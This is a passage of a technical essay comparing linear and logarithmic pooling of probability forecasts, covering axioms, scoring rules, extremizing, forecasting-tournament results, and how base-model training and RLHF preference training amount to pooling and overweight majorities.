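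The two weather forecasters illustrate external Bayesianity. Suppose both learn that it won't rain. If they update before we pool, their probabilities of sun become 62.5 and 93.75 percent, and the linear pool gives 78 percent. If we pool first and then rule out rain, the linear pool gives 77 percent. The logarithmic pool gives 83 percent either way. The two linear results are close because the forecasters gave rain similar probabilities. The gap grows when one forecaster had given the excluded outcome a much higher probability than the other.

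When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, write that unanimity and external Bayesianity imply the logarithmic pool, but Dietrich and List note that some other methods, with weights that vary with the experts' opinions, also satisfy both. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a condition that does single out the logarithmic pool: before rescaling, the pooled value for an outcome may depend only on that outcome and on the probabilities the experts gave it. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that any pool with unanimity, external Bayesianity and a close relative of eventwise independence must copy one expert.

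Dietrich and List defend both disputed axioms as protection against manipulation. Eventwise independence prevents anyone from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions, and external Bayesianity prevents anyone from changing the result by choosing when to reveal a fact.

But each axiom also has a drawback. Eventwise independence forbids the use of some helpful information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials show that one of them deserves no weight, but a linear pool with fixed weights can't use this when it combines their answers about where Nixon lives.

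The linear pool can also imply something that no expert believes. Pennock and Wellman give an example in which two experts both consider two events independent. One expert gives each event a probability of 50 percent, and the other gives them 80 and 60 percent. The linear pool gives the events 65 and 55 percent, so the probability of both happening would be 35.75 percent if they were independent. The pool gives 36.5 percent, which implies a slight connection. The logarithmic pool keeps these two events independent, but it may not when a third event depends on both.

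Dietrich and List argue that even when experts agree on a probability, it may not be the right one for the group. If several climate experts each reach 90 percent from separate evidence, they argue, the group should be more than 90 percent sure. They recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them when the experts' evidence is private, and using the logarithmic pool when the experts have interpreted the same evidence differently. They consider the linear pool a fair procedure but not a good way to use evidence.

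*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that several statisticians had a more basic objection and rejected such tests altogether, because a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. This objection is reasonable if the pool only summarizes opinions, but less convincing if someone acts on the pool as a forecast or an assistant presents it as its own view.

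### Each pool fits a scoring rule

A second way to choose is by how the forecast will be scored. The meteorologist could pick one of the three weather models at random and report its number. Neyman and Roughgarden ask which single forecast guarantees the largest improvement in score over that strategy. The answer is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score.

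In the hurricane example, the linear pool of 35 percent improves on the three models' average Brier score by 0.065 whether the hurricane hits or misses. The pool scores 0.4225 against their average of 0.4875 after a hit, and 0.1225 against 0.1875 after a miss. The logarithmic pool of 31 percent would gain more after a miss (0.094) but almost nothing after a hit (0.007), so its guaranteed improvement is smaller. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool gains 0.17 either way, while the linear pool gains 0.30 after a hit but only 0.10 after a miss.

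Each scoring rule matches a way of averaging because of the forecaster's stake, which is the penalty if the event doesn't happen minus the penalty if it does. Under both rules, the best guarantee comes from taking on the average of the experts' stakes. Under the Brier score, the stake is *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1. This is linear in *p*, so averaging the stakes means averaging the probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the stake is log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is the log-odds, so averaging the stakes means averaging the log-odds.

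The difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent matters a lot under the logarithmic score and hardly at all under the Brier score, so anyone who cares about that difference has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. But the guarantee only compares a pool with a randomly chosen expert, so it doesn't show which pool will come closer to the truth.

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove a result that helps explain the bell curve in the middle. If the logarithmic pool were the true distribution, the experts' logarithmic scores would be closer, on average, to those of a forecaster who knew the true distribution than if any other distribution were true. If temperatures followed the curve centered on 0, each expert would score 2 points worse than a forecaster who knew that curve.

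The linear pool suits a different problem, in which exactly one of the experts is right and the weights are our probabilities for which one it is. The linear pool is then what we should believe, and it is the best forecast to report under any proper scoring rule. Its failure of external Bayesianity is not a defect here. When rain is ruled out, the forecaster who thought rain less likely has done better and should gain weight. Pooling before updating gives that forecaster more weight and yields 77 percent, which is the correct answer in this case. Dietrich and List's verdict on the linear pool leaves out this use of evidence. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) likewise argues that external Bayesianity is unattractive when experts start from different assumptions, and proposes a weaker version that the linear pool satisfies.

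### The logarithmic pool depends on the grouping

Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and another gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both give the first two outcomes a total of 0.5. The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root, which gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, 0.9, gives (0.22, 0.22, 0.56), so the first two outcomes have a total of 0.44. If we had merged those two outcomes before pooling, both experts would have given (0.5, 0.5), so the logarithmic pool would also have been (0.5, 0.5). The linear pool gives the first two outcomes a total of 0.5 either way.

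Experts can agree on the total probability of a group of outcomes but disagree about how to divide it among them. The logarithmic pool then lowers the total, because it reduces the probability of outcomes they disagree about. For example, if two experts assign three outcomes the probabilities (0.499, 0.001, 0.5) and (0.001, 0.499, 0.5), both give the first two a combined probability of 0.5, but the pool gives them 0.08. This does not violate unanimity, which applies only when experts agree on the probability of every outcome. Pettigrew and Weisberg conclude that a logarithmic pool is well defined only once someone has specified the list of outcomes.

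Sometimes the finer list is better. In the monster example, merging beds 1 and 2 would leave both experts with practically even odds between the merged pair and bed 3. The logarithmic pool would then give bed 3 about 50 percent instead of 94.6 percent, losing what the experts had learned by looking. Beds 1 and 2 should stay separate there because the division reflects what each expert saw. If it reflected only a choice of words, the same arithmetic would produce a false result.

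With language models, it often does reflect only a choice of words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how the split of probability between wordings, which can mislead greedy decoding, also causes errors when models rank multiple-choice options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost this way by adding up what the model gives to unlisted wordings of the listed answers.

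Logarithmic pooling can make a difference in vocabulary look like strong evidence for another answer. Suppose one model gives "computer" 40 percent, "PC" 10 and "phone" 50, and another swaps the numbers for "computer" and "PC". Both are evenly split between a computer and a phone, but the logarithmic pool of the strings gives "phone" 56 percent. If each model almost always used its preferred word for a computer, the pool would give "phone" 92 percent. Grouping the strings by meaning before pooling solves the problem. The linear pool also needs grouping to report results by answer, but the grouping can come before or after pooling.

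Pooling one word at a time causes a further problem. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that most methods for combining language models pool their probabilities for the next token rather than for whole strings. Suppose two models both start an answer with "red" half the time and with "fish" the other half. After "red", one nearly always continues with "wine" and the other with "meat". A logarithmic pool of the first word gives "red" 50 percent. But if the models' preferences are as strong as in the (0.499, 0.001, 0.5) example, a logarithmic pool of whole answers gives those starting with "red" only 8 percent, because none of them is likely under both models. Word-by-word pooling sets the probability of "red" before this disagreement appears, then rescales the probabilities of the second word to sum to 1, so the disagreement never lowers the probability of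 "red". The paper's remedy is to develop many partial answers in parallel and reweight them. The result approaches the pool of whole strings as the number of partial answers grows.

Linear pooling has the same problem when applied word by word. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts give one event probabilities of 20 and 80 percent. If that event happens, they give a second event 40 and 80 percent, respectively. The linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities that both events happen, gives 36 percent. Averaging step by step gives 50 percent for the first event and 60 percent for the second if the first happens, or 30 percent for both. Starting with the second event instead gives 33 percent.

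The step-by-step result is too low because it gives both experts equal weight on the second event, although the one who expected the first event should now get more. Using a linear pool of language models' whole replies means picking one model at random and letting it write the entire reply. Averaging word by word means picking a model again before every word, which can produce a sentence that neither model was likely to write.

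## Which way of pooling has forecast better?

Logarithmic pooling has the better record on forecasts of world events, though linear pooling has done as well or better in some groups with overconfident members. Much of the difference arises because the logarithmic pool usually gives more extreme probabilities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the linear pool nearly caught up once its probabilities were made more extreme too. How confident a pooled forecast should be depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

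### Two calibrated experts, one miscalibrated pool

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. Two experts each see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each expert should now give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads (add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide). Because the experts agree, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4.

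Each expert is calibrated. When one sees heads, the other also sees heads two times in three, and the next toss then comes up heads 75 percent of the time. In the remaining third of cases, the other expert sees tails, and the chance of heads is 50 percent. The overall chance of heads is therefore 2/3, as the first expert said. But the pool gives 2/3 only when both experts have seen heads, and the correct forecast is then 75 percent.

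Pooling still improves the forecasts here, even though the pool is less well calibrated than its members. The expected Brier score is 0.222 for a single expert, 0.213 for either pool and 0.208 for someone who saw both tosses.

This problem extends beyond coins. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) recounts Hora's 2004 proof that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is never calibrated. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting found a similar problem for yes-or-no events, where the linear pool's probabilities are, on average, not extreme enough. Their 2011 paper, which covers both kinds of forecast, calls a pooling formula coherent if there is at least one situation in which the experts use their information perfectly, sometimes disagree, and the formula always gives the right probability in light of their forecasts. No linear pool that gives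 every expert some weight is coherent.

A short argument shows why, for two equally weighted experts and a yes-or-no event. Call their forecasts *p* and *q*, and suppose that (*p* + *q*)/2 is always the right probability given both. When *p* is 60 percent, the event happens 60 percent of the time, so (*p* + *q*)/2 must average 60 percent in those cases, and so must *q*. The same holds for every other value of *p*, and with *p* and *q* swapped. It follows that *p*², *q*² and *pq* all have the same average, so the average of (*p* − *q*)², which equals *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², is zero. The two forecasts are therefore always equal, and averaging them changes nothing.

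The logarithmic pool has the same problem, as the coin example shows. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the finding of underconfidence applies to every kind of average that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts.

Gneiting and Ranjan argue that linear pooling has worked so well in practice because it tends to spread forecasts out. This harms calibrated forecasts but improves ones that are too narrow, and real forecasters are rarely perfect. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore conclude that coherence has limited practical relevance.

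### How far to push the pooled forecast

Extremizing corrects the coin forecast by multiplying its log-odds by some factor *a*. The experts' 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, and the right answer of 3/4 means odds of 3 to 1, so

*a* × log 2 = log 3, which gives *a* = log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.58.

Adding the two experts' log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their average by 2, would give a forecast of 80 percent. That is too high. The first toss already reveals part of what the second reveals about the coin, so the first head doubles the odds but the second multiplies them by only 1.5.

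Now suppose both experts saw the same toss. Their forecasts are again 2/3 and 2/3, but there is only one piece of evidence, so 2/3 is the right answer and the factor should be 1. Extremizing by 1.58 would produce a 75 percent forecast for something that happens 67 percent of the time. Nobody could choose between the two factors by looking at the forecasts, which are identical. (Repeated samples from one language model are closer to the case of the shared toss, since a single set of training data lies behind them all.)

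The right factor also depends on the size of the group and on what its members see, even when we know that their evidence doesn't overlap. If three experts each see a different toss, and all three are heads, the right odds are 4 to 1 and the factor is 2. With ten experts it is about 3.5. If one of the three sees tails instead, the right factor for the logarithmic pool is about 1.75.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, identify another cause of underconfidence besides this missing information. Probabilities can't go above 100 percent or below 0, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the average towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports log-odds of 3, or 95 percent, and two forecasters miss by 2 in opposite directions, so they report 99 and 73 percent. The linear pool is 86 percent, while averaging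 the log-odds gives 95 percent. Baron and colleagues note that this distortion doesn't affect the median, or arguably the mean of the log-odds, but that missing information affects both of these as well as the linear pool.

This gives the logarithmic pool an advantage with noisy forecasters that is unrelated to the axioms. It also shows that cancelling noise and combining information are separate ways in which pooling might help. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) divide the gains from pooling in geopolitical tournaments into reductions in bias, reductions in noise and better use of information. In the coin example, the pool lacks information, but there is no noise to cancel because the experts make no errors.

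If that account is right, the average forecast of people who already share what they know should need less extremizing, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that it does. Extremizing generally improved average forecasts, but the average of a team of superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records, often needed very little or none. The averages of forecasters who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less.

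### Tournaments, quizzes and football

In 2010 the US government started a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts of geopolitical events. Much of the research on extremizing grew out of such tournaments. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their own method, a logarithmic pool with an extremizing factor estimated from the data, had the best Brier score. The plain logarithmic pool did better than the linear pool and the median, but worse than some of the more complex methods.

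*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) found almost no difference between linear and logarithmic pooling. Seaver gave 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers to ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students. Each person chose an answer and stated a probability that it was right. Converted to Brier scores, the results before any discussion were 0.219 for the linear pool and 0.215 for the logarithmic pool, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average individual scored 0.253, slightly worse than someone who always says 50 percent.

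Seaver also tried adding the four members' log-odds instead of averaging them, which amounts to extremizing by a factor of 4. This removed the benefit of pooling, and the score returned to about 0.25. He then tried factors from 1 to 10, and 1 was the best. He concluded that the members had little independent information. That is plausible for students answering trivia questions, but their overconfidence would also have favored a low factor.

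Discussion made groups' pooled probabilities more extreme, as extremizing does, but less well calibrated. Seaver suspected that group members had treated one another's answers as new evidence when those answers mostly repeated what they already knew.

The difference between the pools was much larger when participants in the same experiment estimated percentages. They described their uncertainty about each true figure with a bell-like curve. The middle half of a curve should contain the true figure 50 percent of the time, but it did so only 29 percent of the time for individuals, compared with 52 percent for the linear pool and 30 percent for the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool came out about as narrow as its members' curves, as it did with the two temperature forecasts of −2 and 2, so it was about as overconfident as they were. The linear pool's extra width would be a fault with calibrated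 experts, but here it offset the participants' overconfidence.

Linear pooling also did better in a contest on American football. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, by Reeves and Pennock, analyzes probabilities that thousands of players gave for hundreds of National Football League games. The players were scored with a version of the Brier score. Only 6 of 2,231 players beat the average of the whole crowd, and only 5 percent beat a typical average of ten players. The plain average of the probabilities beat the geometric mean, and it beat every power mean of the odds, a family that includes the logarithmic pool. Averaging the odds did better only when Reeves and Pennock could pick out the best players in advance and pool them alone.

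The distribution of scores may explain this. About 64 percent of players did better than the average individual score, so a minority with very bad scores must have pulled that average down. Under this kind of scoring, forecasters do very badly by being confident and wrong. Such errors damage a logarithmic pool more than a linear one, and proven experts make fewer of them.

Metaculus offers a larger test with a wider range of topics. The table compares ways of pooling forecasts on 847 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better.

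| Pool | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, newer forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 |
| Logarithmic | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 |
| Logarithmic, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 |

The logarithmic pool beats the linear pool in every column, including under the Brier score, even though the linear pool has the larger guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert under that score.

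The logarithmic pool may have scored better in the table because the forecasters were underconfident, rather than because averaging log-odds is a better way to combine what people know. In that case, any method that gives more extreme answers would have scored better. A later comparison on 899 Metaculus questions tested this by extremizing both pools, each by roughly the factor that worked best for it. With equal weights, the factor was 1.5 for the logarithmic pool and 1.6 for the linear pool. The Brier scores were then 0.126 and 0.127, which reduced the gap from 0.008 to 0.001. The logarithmic pool kept a small advantage under the logarithmic score, at 0.391 to 0.399. So on these questions, most of its gain under the Brier score came from its greater confidence.

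### When the choice of formula matters

On many questions the two pools give nearly the same result. For forecasts of 20 and 60 percent, the linear pool is 40 percent and the logarithmic pool is 38. In a simulation of groups of ten forecasts, mostly between 10 and 90 percent, the pools typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points. When the forecasts ranged from about 1 to 99 percent, the gap reached 18 points. Few of Seaver's students gave very extreme probabilities, which may be why he found so little difference on the two-answer questions.

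How forecasts are weighted can matter more than which pool is used. On Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the linear pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the logarithmic pool did. This makes sense because an old forecast may predate important news.

Other kinds of weight have a mixed record. Seaver tried weights based on how highly group members rated themselves and one another, and they hardly changed the scores. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research, most of it on forecasts that give a single number without probabilities. Equal weights have proved very hard to beat, even by schemes that should do better in theory. One reason is that errors in estimating weights from past results can cancel the gain. In M4, a competition on forecasting time series, a simple equal-weight combination came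 third for yearly data.

More recent research on human crowds has also focused on weights. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a project that trained a statistical model to predict the outcomes of geopolitical events from features of the forecasts. Using the model's output as weights improved on a baseline that weighted people by their confidence. The result is encouraging for learned weights but doesn't settle whether to average probabilities or log-odds.

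The choice of formula matters most when one forecaster is an overconfident outlier. If four people say 90 percent and a fifth says 0.01 percent, the linear pool is 72 percent, the logarithmic pool is 48 and the median is still 90. The logarithmic pool's large drop is right only if the fifth person knows something the others don't. The Metaculus comparison was a mild test of how outliers affect the pools, because it counted no forecast below 1 percent or above 99. If the fifth forecast is raised to 1 percent, the linear pool is still 72 percent but the logarithmic pool rises to 70. A large crowd also dilutes an outlier. Someone pooling five unrestricted forecasts therefore can't assume the logarithmic pool will do as well as it did on Metaculus.

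Extremizing has a similar weakness, since it improves the score a little when the forecast leaned the right way and worsens it a lot when it didn't. A factor of 2.5 turns 90 percent into 99.6. If the event happens, the logarithmic score improves from 0.11 to almost 0, but if it doesn't, the score worsens from 2.3 to 5.5. The change improves the average score only if events given 90 percent happen at least 97 percent of the time. This explains the last row of the table, where a factor of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score but made the logarithmic score clearly worse.

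The milder factor of 1.5 improved both scores, but it was chosen partly in hindsight. Some factor will always improve the past scores of a set of forecasts unless they are already perfectly calibrated. A factor is useful only if it also works on the next questions, and Metaculus forecasters went from 22 percent underconfident before 2020, on one measure, to only 4 percent in the following period. When the factor for each question came from the previous 100 questions, extremizing made practically no difference over the most recent 200 or so.

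### Extremizing when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that doesn't depend on hindsight. They imagine an opponent who knows which pooling method we have chosen and arranges the experts' information to make that method perform as badly as possible. Someone who knew everything the experts know between them would reduce the squared error by some amount compared with the starting estimate. They ask what share of that reduction a method can guarantee.

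No pooling formula can guarantee an accurate forecast for every way that information might be divided among forecasters. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coin flips and must say how likely it is that the coins match. Each can only say 50 percent, although together they would know for certain, and no formula can recover the answer from two forecasts of 50 percent. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume a form of diminishing returns, in which an extra piece of information is worth less to someone who already has more.

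Under this assumption, trusting a random member of a group of five guarantees 20 percent of the possible improvement. Averaging all five guarantees 34 percent, and averaging then extremizing guarantees 41 percent. The extremizing factor that gives the best guarantee depends on group size and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows.

Extremizing pushes the average away from the starting estimate, which need not be in the middle of the scale. In one example, the starting estimate for economic growth is the past average of 3 percent a year, and three models predict 3.5, 1.5 and −1 percent, for an average of 1.3 percent. Together, the predictions give reason to expect lower growth than usual, so extremizing lowers the estimate further, to 0.5 percent if the factor is 1.5.

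The starting point can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers a pooled probability. Suppose an event normally happens 10 percent of the time, and several forecasters with different information all say 20 percent. Each has found evidence that the event is more likely than usual. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 away from 10 percent raises the forecast to 27 percent. Extremizing away from 50 percent, as people often do, lowers it to 11 percent and discards nearly all of that evidence.

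Neyman and Roughgarden's proof is about estimates of quantities under squared error, so applying it to log-odds is an extrapolation. The extrapolation still did well on the 899 Metaculus questions, about 36 percent of which had resolved as "yes". With equal weights, pushing the logarithmic pool away from 36 percent gave a Brier score of 0.120, compared with 0.126 for pushing it away from 50 percent. Part of that gain is again hindsight, because the 36 percent came from the same questions.

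Their paper also shows how much is lost by not knowing how far the experts' information overlaps. Suppose ten experts estimate a quantity that is either a single number they have all seen or the sum of ten independent numbers, of which each expert has seen a different one. In the first case, their average is already right, so the factor should be 1. In the second, the average is only a tenth as far from the starting estimate as it should be, so the factor should be 10. Someone who can't tell which case applies does best with a factor of about 1.8, which achieves only a third of the possible improvement in either case.

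## Is preference training a kind of pooling?

Preference training is partly a kind of pooling. A base model approximates a linear pool of the people who wrote its training text. If developers then train it on the average of several raters' scores, the ideal result is a logarithmic pool of the models that would suit each rater best. In practice, developers usually fit one score to all the raters' comparisons mixed together, which is a different kind of average. Common settings then greatly exaggerate any majority. Some narrowing also comes from imitation, which needn't involve pooling.

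### A base model averages its authors

Training on text minimizes the log loss, which is the logarithmic score of the model's forecast for the next word. Suppose that after a certain context the next word is *x* a fraction *f*(*x*) of the time, and the model gives it probability *q*(*x*). The average loss is

−Σ *f*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ *f*(*x*) log *f*(*x*) + Σ *f*(*x*) log [*f*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

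The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between *f* and *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible model therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text.

Those frequencies come from many authors. Suppose author *i* wrote a share *w*ᵢ of the text, writes the context *c* with probability *p*ᵢ(*c*), and then continues with *x* with probability *p*ᵢ(*x* | *c*). Of all the occurrences of this context, the share written by author *i* is

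*v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*) / [*w*₁ *p*₁(*c*) + … + *w*ₙ *p*ₙ(*c*)]

and the frequency of *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *v*₁ *p*₁(*x* | *c*) + … + *v*ₙ *p*ₙ(*x* | *c*)

This is a linear pool that gives more weight to authors who were more likely to write the context. Suppose a doctor and a novelist wrote equal amounts, and the doctor is nine times as likely as the novelist to write "The patient presented with". After those words, the doctor has a weight of 90 percent. If the doctor continues with "fever" half the time and the novelist a tenth of the time, the model should give "fever" a probability of 46 percent.

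In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state the result for experts with equal weights. If the weights can change with the context, they shift after every word towards the authors who would have written it, which also avoids the problem with averaging language models word by word. An ideal base model's replies therefore have the same distribution as the replies of one author picked at random from those who fit the question.

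The pool doesn't record why the authors' answers differ. A 60/30/10 split could mean that 60 percent of authors always say A, or that every author says A 60 percent of the time.

### Averaging rewards gives a logarithmic pool

In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of replies to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to get high scores. To limit drift, they usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the assistant's distribution of answers moves away from the one it started with. The starting model has often already learned by imitation, but the algebra is the same if we call it the base model.

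Let *p*₀(*x*) be the base model's probability for answer *x*, *p*(*x*) the trained model's, *r*(*x*) the reward and *b* the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

Σ *p*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − *b* Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

*p*\*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*) = *b* log [*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)] + *b* log *Z*. If we put this into the expression above, *p*₀ cancels and we are left with

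*b* log *Z* − *b* Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *p*\*(*x*)]

Only the sum depends on the trained model. It is another KL divergence, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches when the model matches *p*\*. The ideal assistant therefore gives each answer with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward / *b*).

Now suppose the reward is a weighted average of several raters' rewards, *r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, with weights that add up to one. If we trained a separate model for rater *i*, its ideal distribution *p*ᵢ would be proportional to *p*₀ exp(*r*ᵢ/*b*). The weighted geometric mean of these distributions is proportional to

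*p*₀^(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) × exp[(*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ)/*b*] = *p*₀ exp(*r*/*b*)

Training one model on the average reward therefore has the same ideal result as training one model per rater and taking their logarithmic pool. This requires the raters' models to start from the same base model and have the same penalty weight.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this relationship to combine models trained for different aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without training a new one. They raise each model's probability for each word to the power of that model's weight, then multiply the results. The algebra is the same as for pooling people's views, though here the pool is made up of aims. With three aims weighted equally, the combination earned 12.8 percent more reward than a model made by averaging the three models'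 parameters. When the aims were harmlessness and humor, it did worse than a model trained on a mixture of the two, possibly because multiplying word by word only approximates the pool of whole replies.

Suppose two raters disagree about answers A, B and C. The first gives them rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0.8. If the base model gives all three equally often and *b* is 0.1, the first rater's ideal model gives A 88 percent of the time and C 12 percent, while the second's gives B 88 percent of the time and C 12 percent. The average rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so a model trained on them gives C 91 percent of the time. Like the logarithmic pool of two temperature forecasts, this model favors a middle option that neither of the original distributions favors.

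Both raters gain from this, each getting an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.54 from a linear pool of their two models, which would mostly alternate between A and B. The compromise is good if the rewards are accurate, but a user who nearly always gets C can't tell that it was neither rater's first choice.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of a rater choosing A over B are *e* raised to the difference in their rewards. If raters prefer A to B 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5, so the difference in reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With an even base model and a *b* of 0.1, the trained model's odds are

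exp(log 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

That makes A's share about 98 percent. The table shows how often the ideal model answers A for other majorities and penalties, again with an even base model.

| Raters who prefer A | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write that developers typically choose a *b* between 0.01 and 0.1. They conclude that preference training overweights majorities by several orders of magnitude. However, the value of *b* means little without the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling *b*.

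By the same arithmetic, preference training can make the model in the 60/30/10 example answer A almost every time. Suppose raters' preferences match the base model's split, so they prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and A to C by 6 to 1. If *b* is 0.1, the trained model's odds of A over B are 2 (from the base model) times 2¹⁰ (from the raters), or 2,048 to 1. It would answer A 99.95 percent of the time, and 100 samples would most likely all be A.

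On the log-odds scale, reducing *b* from 1 to 0.1 moves the model ten times as far from its starting point, which is the same as extremizing by a factor of 10. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for large groups was about 1.73, and it was meant to make up for evidence that an average leaves out. Reducing *b* adds no evidence, and the raters still prefer A by 60 to 40.

Odds of 58 to 1 would be right in some situations. Suppose one of the two answers is really better, each is equally likely to be that one at first, and each rater independently recognizes it 60 percent of the time. Every vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and every vote for B divides them by 1.5. If 50 raters split 30 to 20, A leads by ten votes, so the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If ten raters split 6 to 4, the odds are 1.5², which makes A 69 percent likely to be better. Preference training with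 a *b* of 0.1 would give A a probability of 98 percent in both cases, because the fitted reward depends on the proportion of votes and not on their number.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small chess model to predict the moves of online players rated up to 1000. When they sharpened its output by lowering the temperature almost to zero, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than any particular player's move. In the researchers' mathematical model, such a gain is impossible without sharpening, because the average of equally weighted experts can never earn more expected reward than the best of them. A chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the training games.

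Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting can help when raters disagree because of random errors. They note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one widely used set of comparisons, and that much of this may be noise. But when 60 percent of people like one answer and 40 percent like another, neither group is making an error, and no number of votes would justify treating the majority's answer as the answer for 98 percent of people. A single *b* for all questions applies the same sharpening to both kinds of disagreement.

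### What causes the collapse?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts the collapse. The second account is right about the direction of the penalty's effect. With no penalty, even a 51 to 49 majority would lead the ideal model to answer A every time, since A has the higher reward. A larger *b* reduces this tendency.

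But a larger *b* pulls the model towards the base model, which may be far from what raters want. Slocum and colleagues object that the penalty both keeps answers varied and keeps them close to the base model's, with one number controlling both effects.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the base model's influence. When *b* is 1, the trained model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters', so they match the raters' odds only if the base model is evenly split. If the base model and the raters both favor A by 60 to 40, the trained model gives A 69 percent of the time, because in effect it counts the same majority twice. If the base model gives B only 1 percent of the time and raters prefer B by 60 to 40, B's share rises to just 1.5 percent. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero however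 much raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse and point out that a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it.

In their experiments with two openly available models, they drew random pairs of replies and compared the probabilities within each pair. The starting model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length was partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer replies usually have far lower probabilities.

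This makes it doubtful that the experiment measured a loss of opinions. A model can give two opinions equally often even if any particular long reply is far less likely than any particular short one. To find out what happens to an opinion, we have to add up all the texts that express it. The formula then becomes

trained share of A ∝ base share of A × average of exp(*r*/*b*) over the base model's wordings of A

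Because of the exponential, the best-scoring wordings dominate this average. Suppose every wording of A has a reward of 0, while half the wordings of B have 0.4 and half have −0.4. The two answers have the same average reward, but if the base model is evenly split between them and *b* is 0.1, B ends up with 96 percent. Raters who only meant to reward good writing could therefore decide which opinion the assistant gives.

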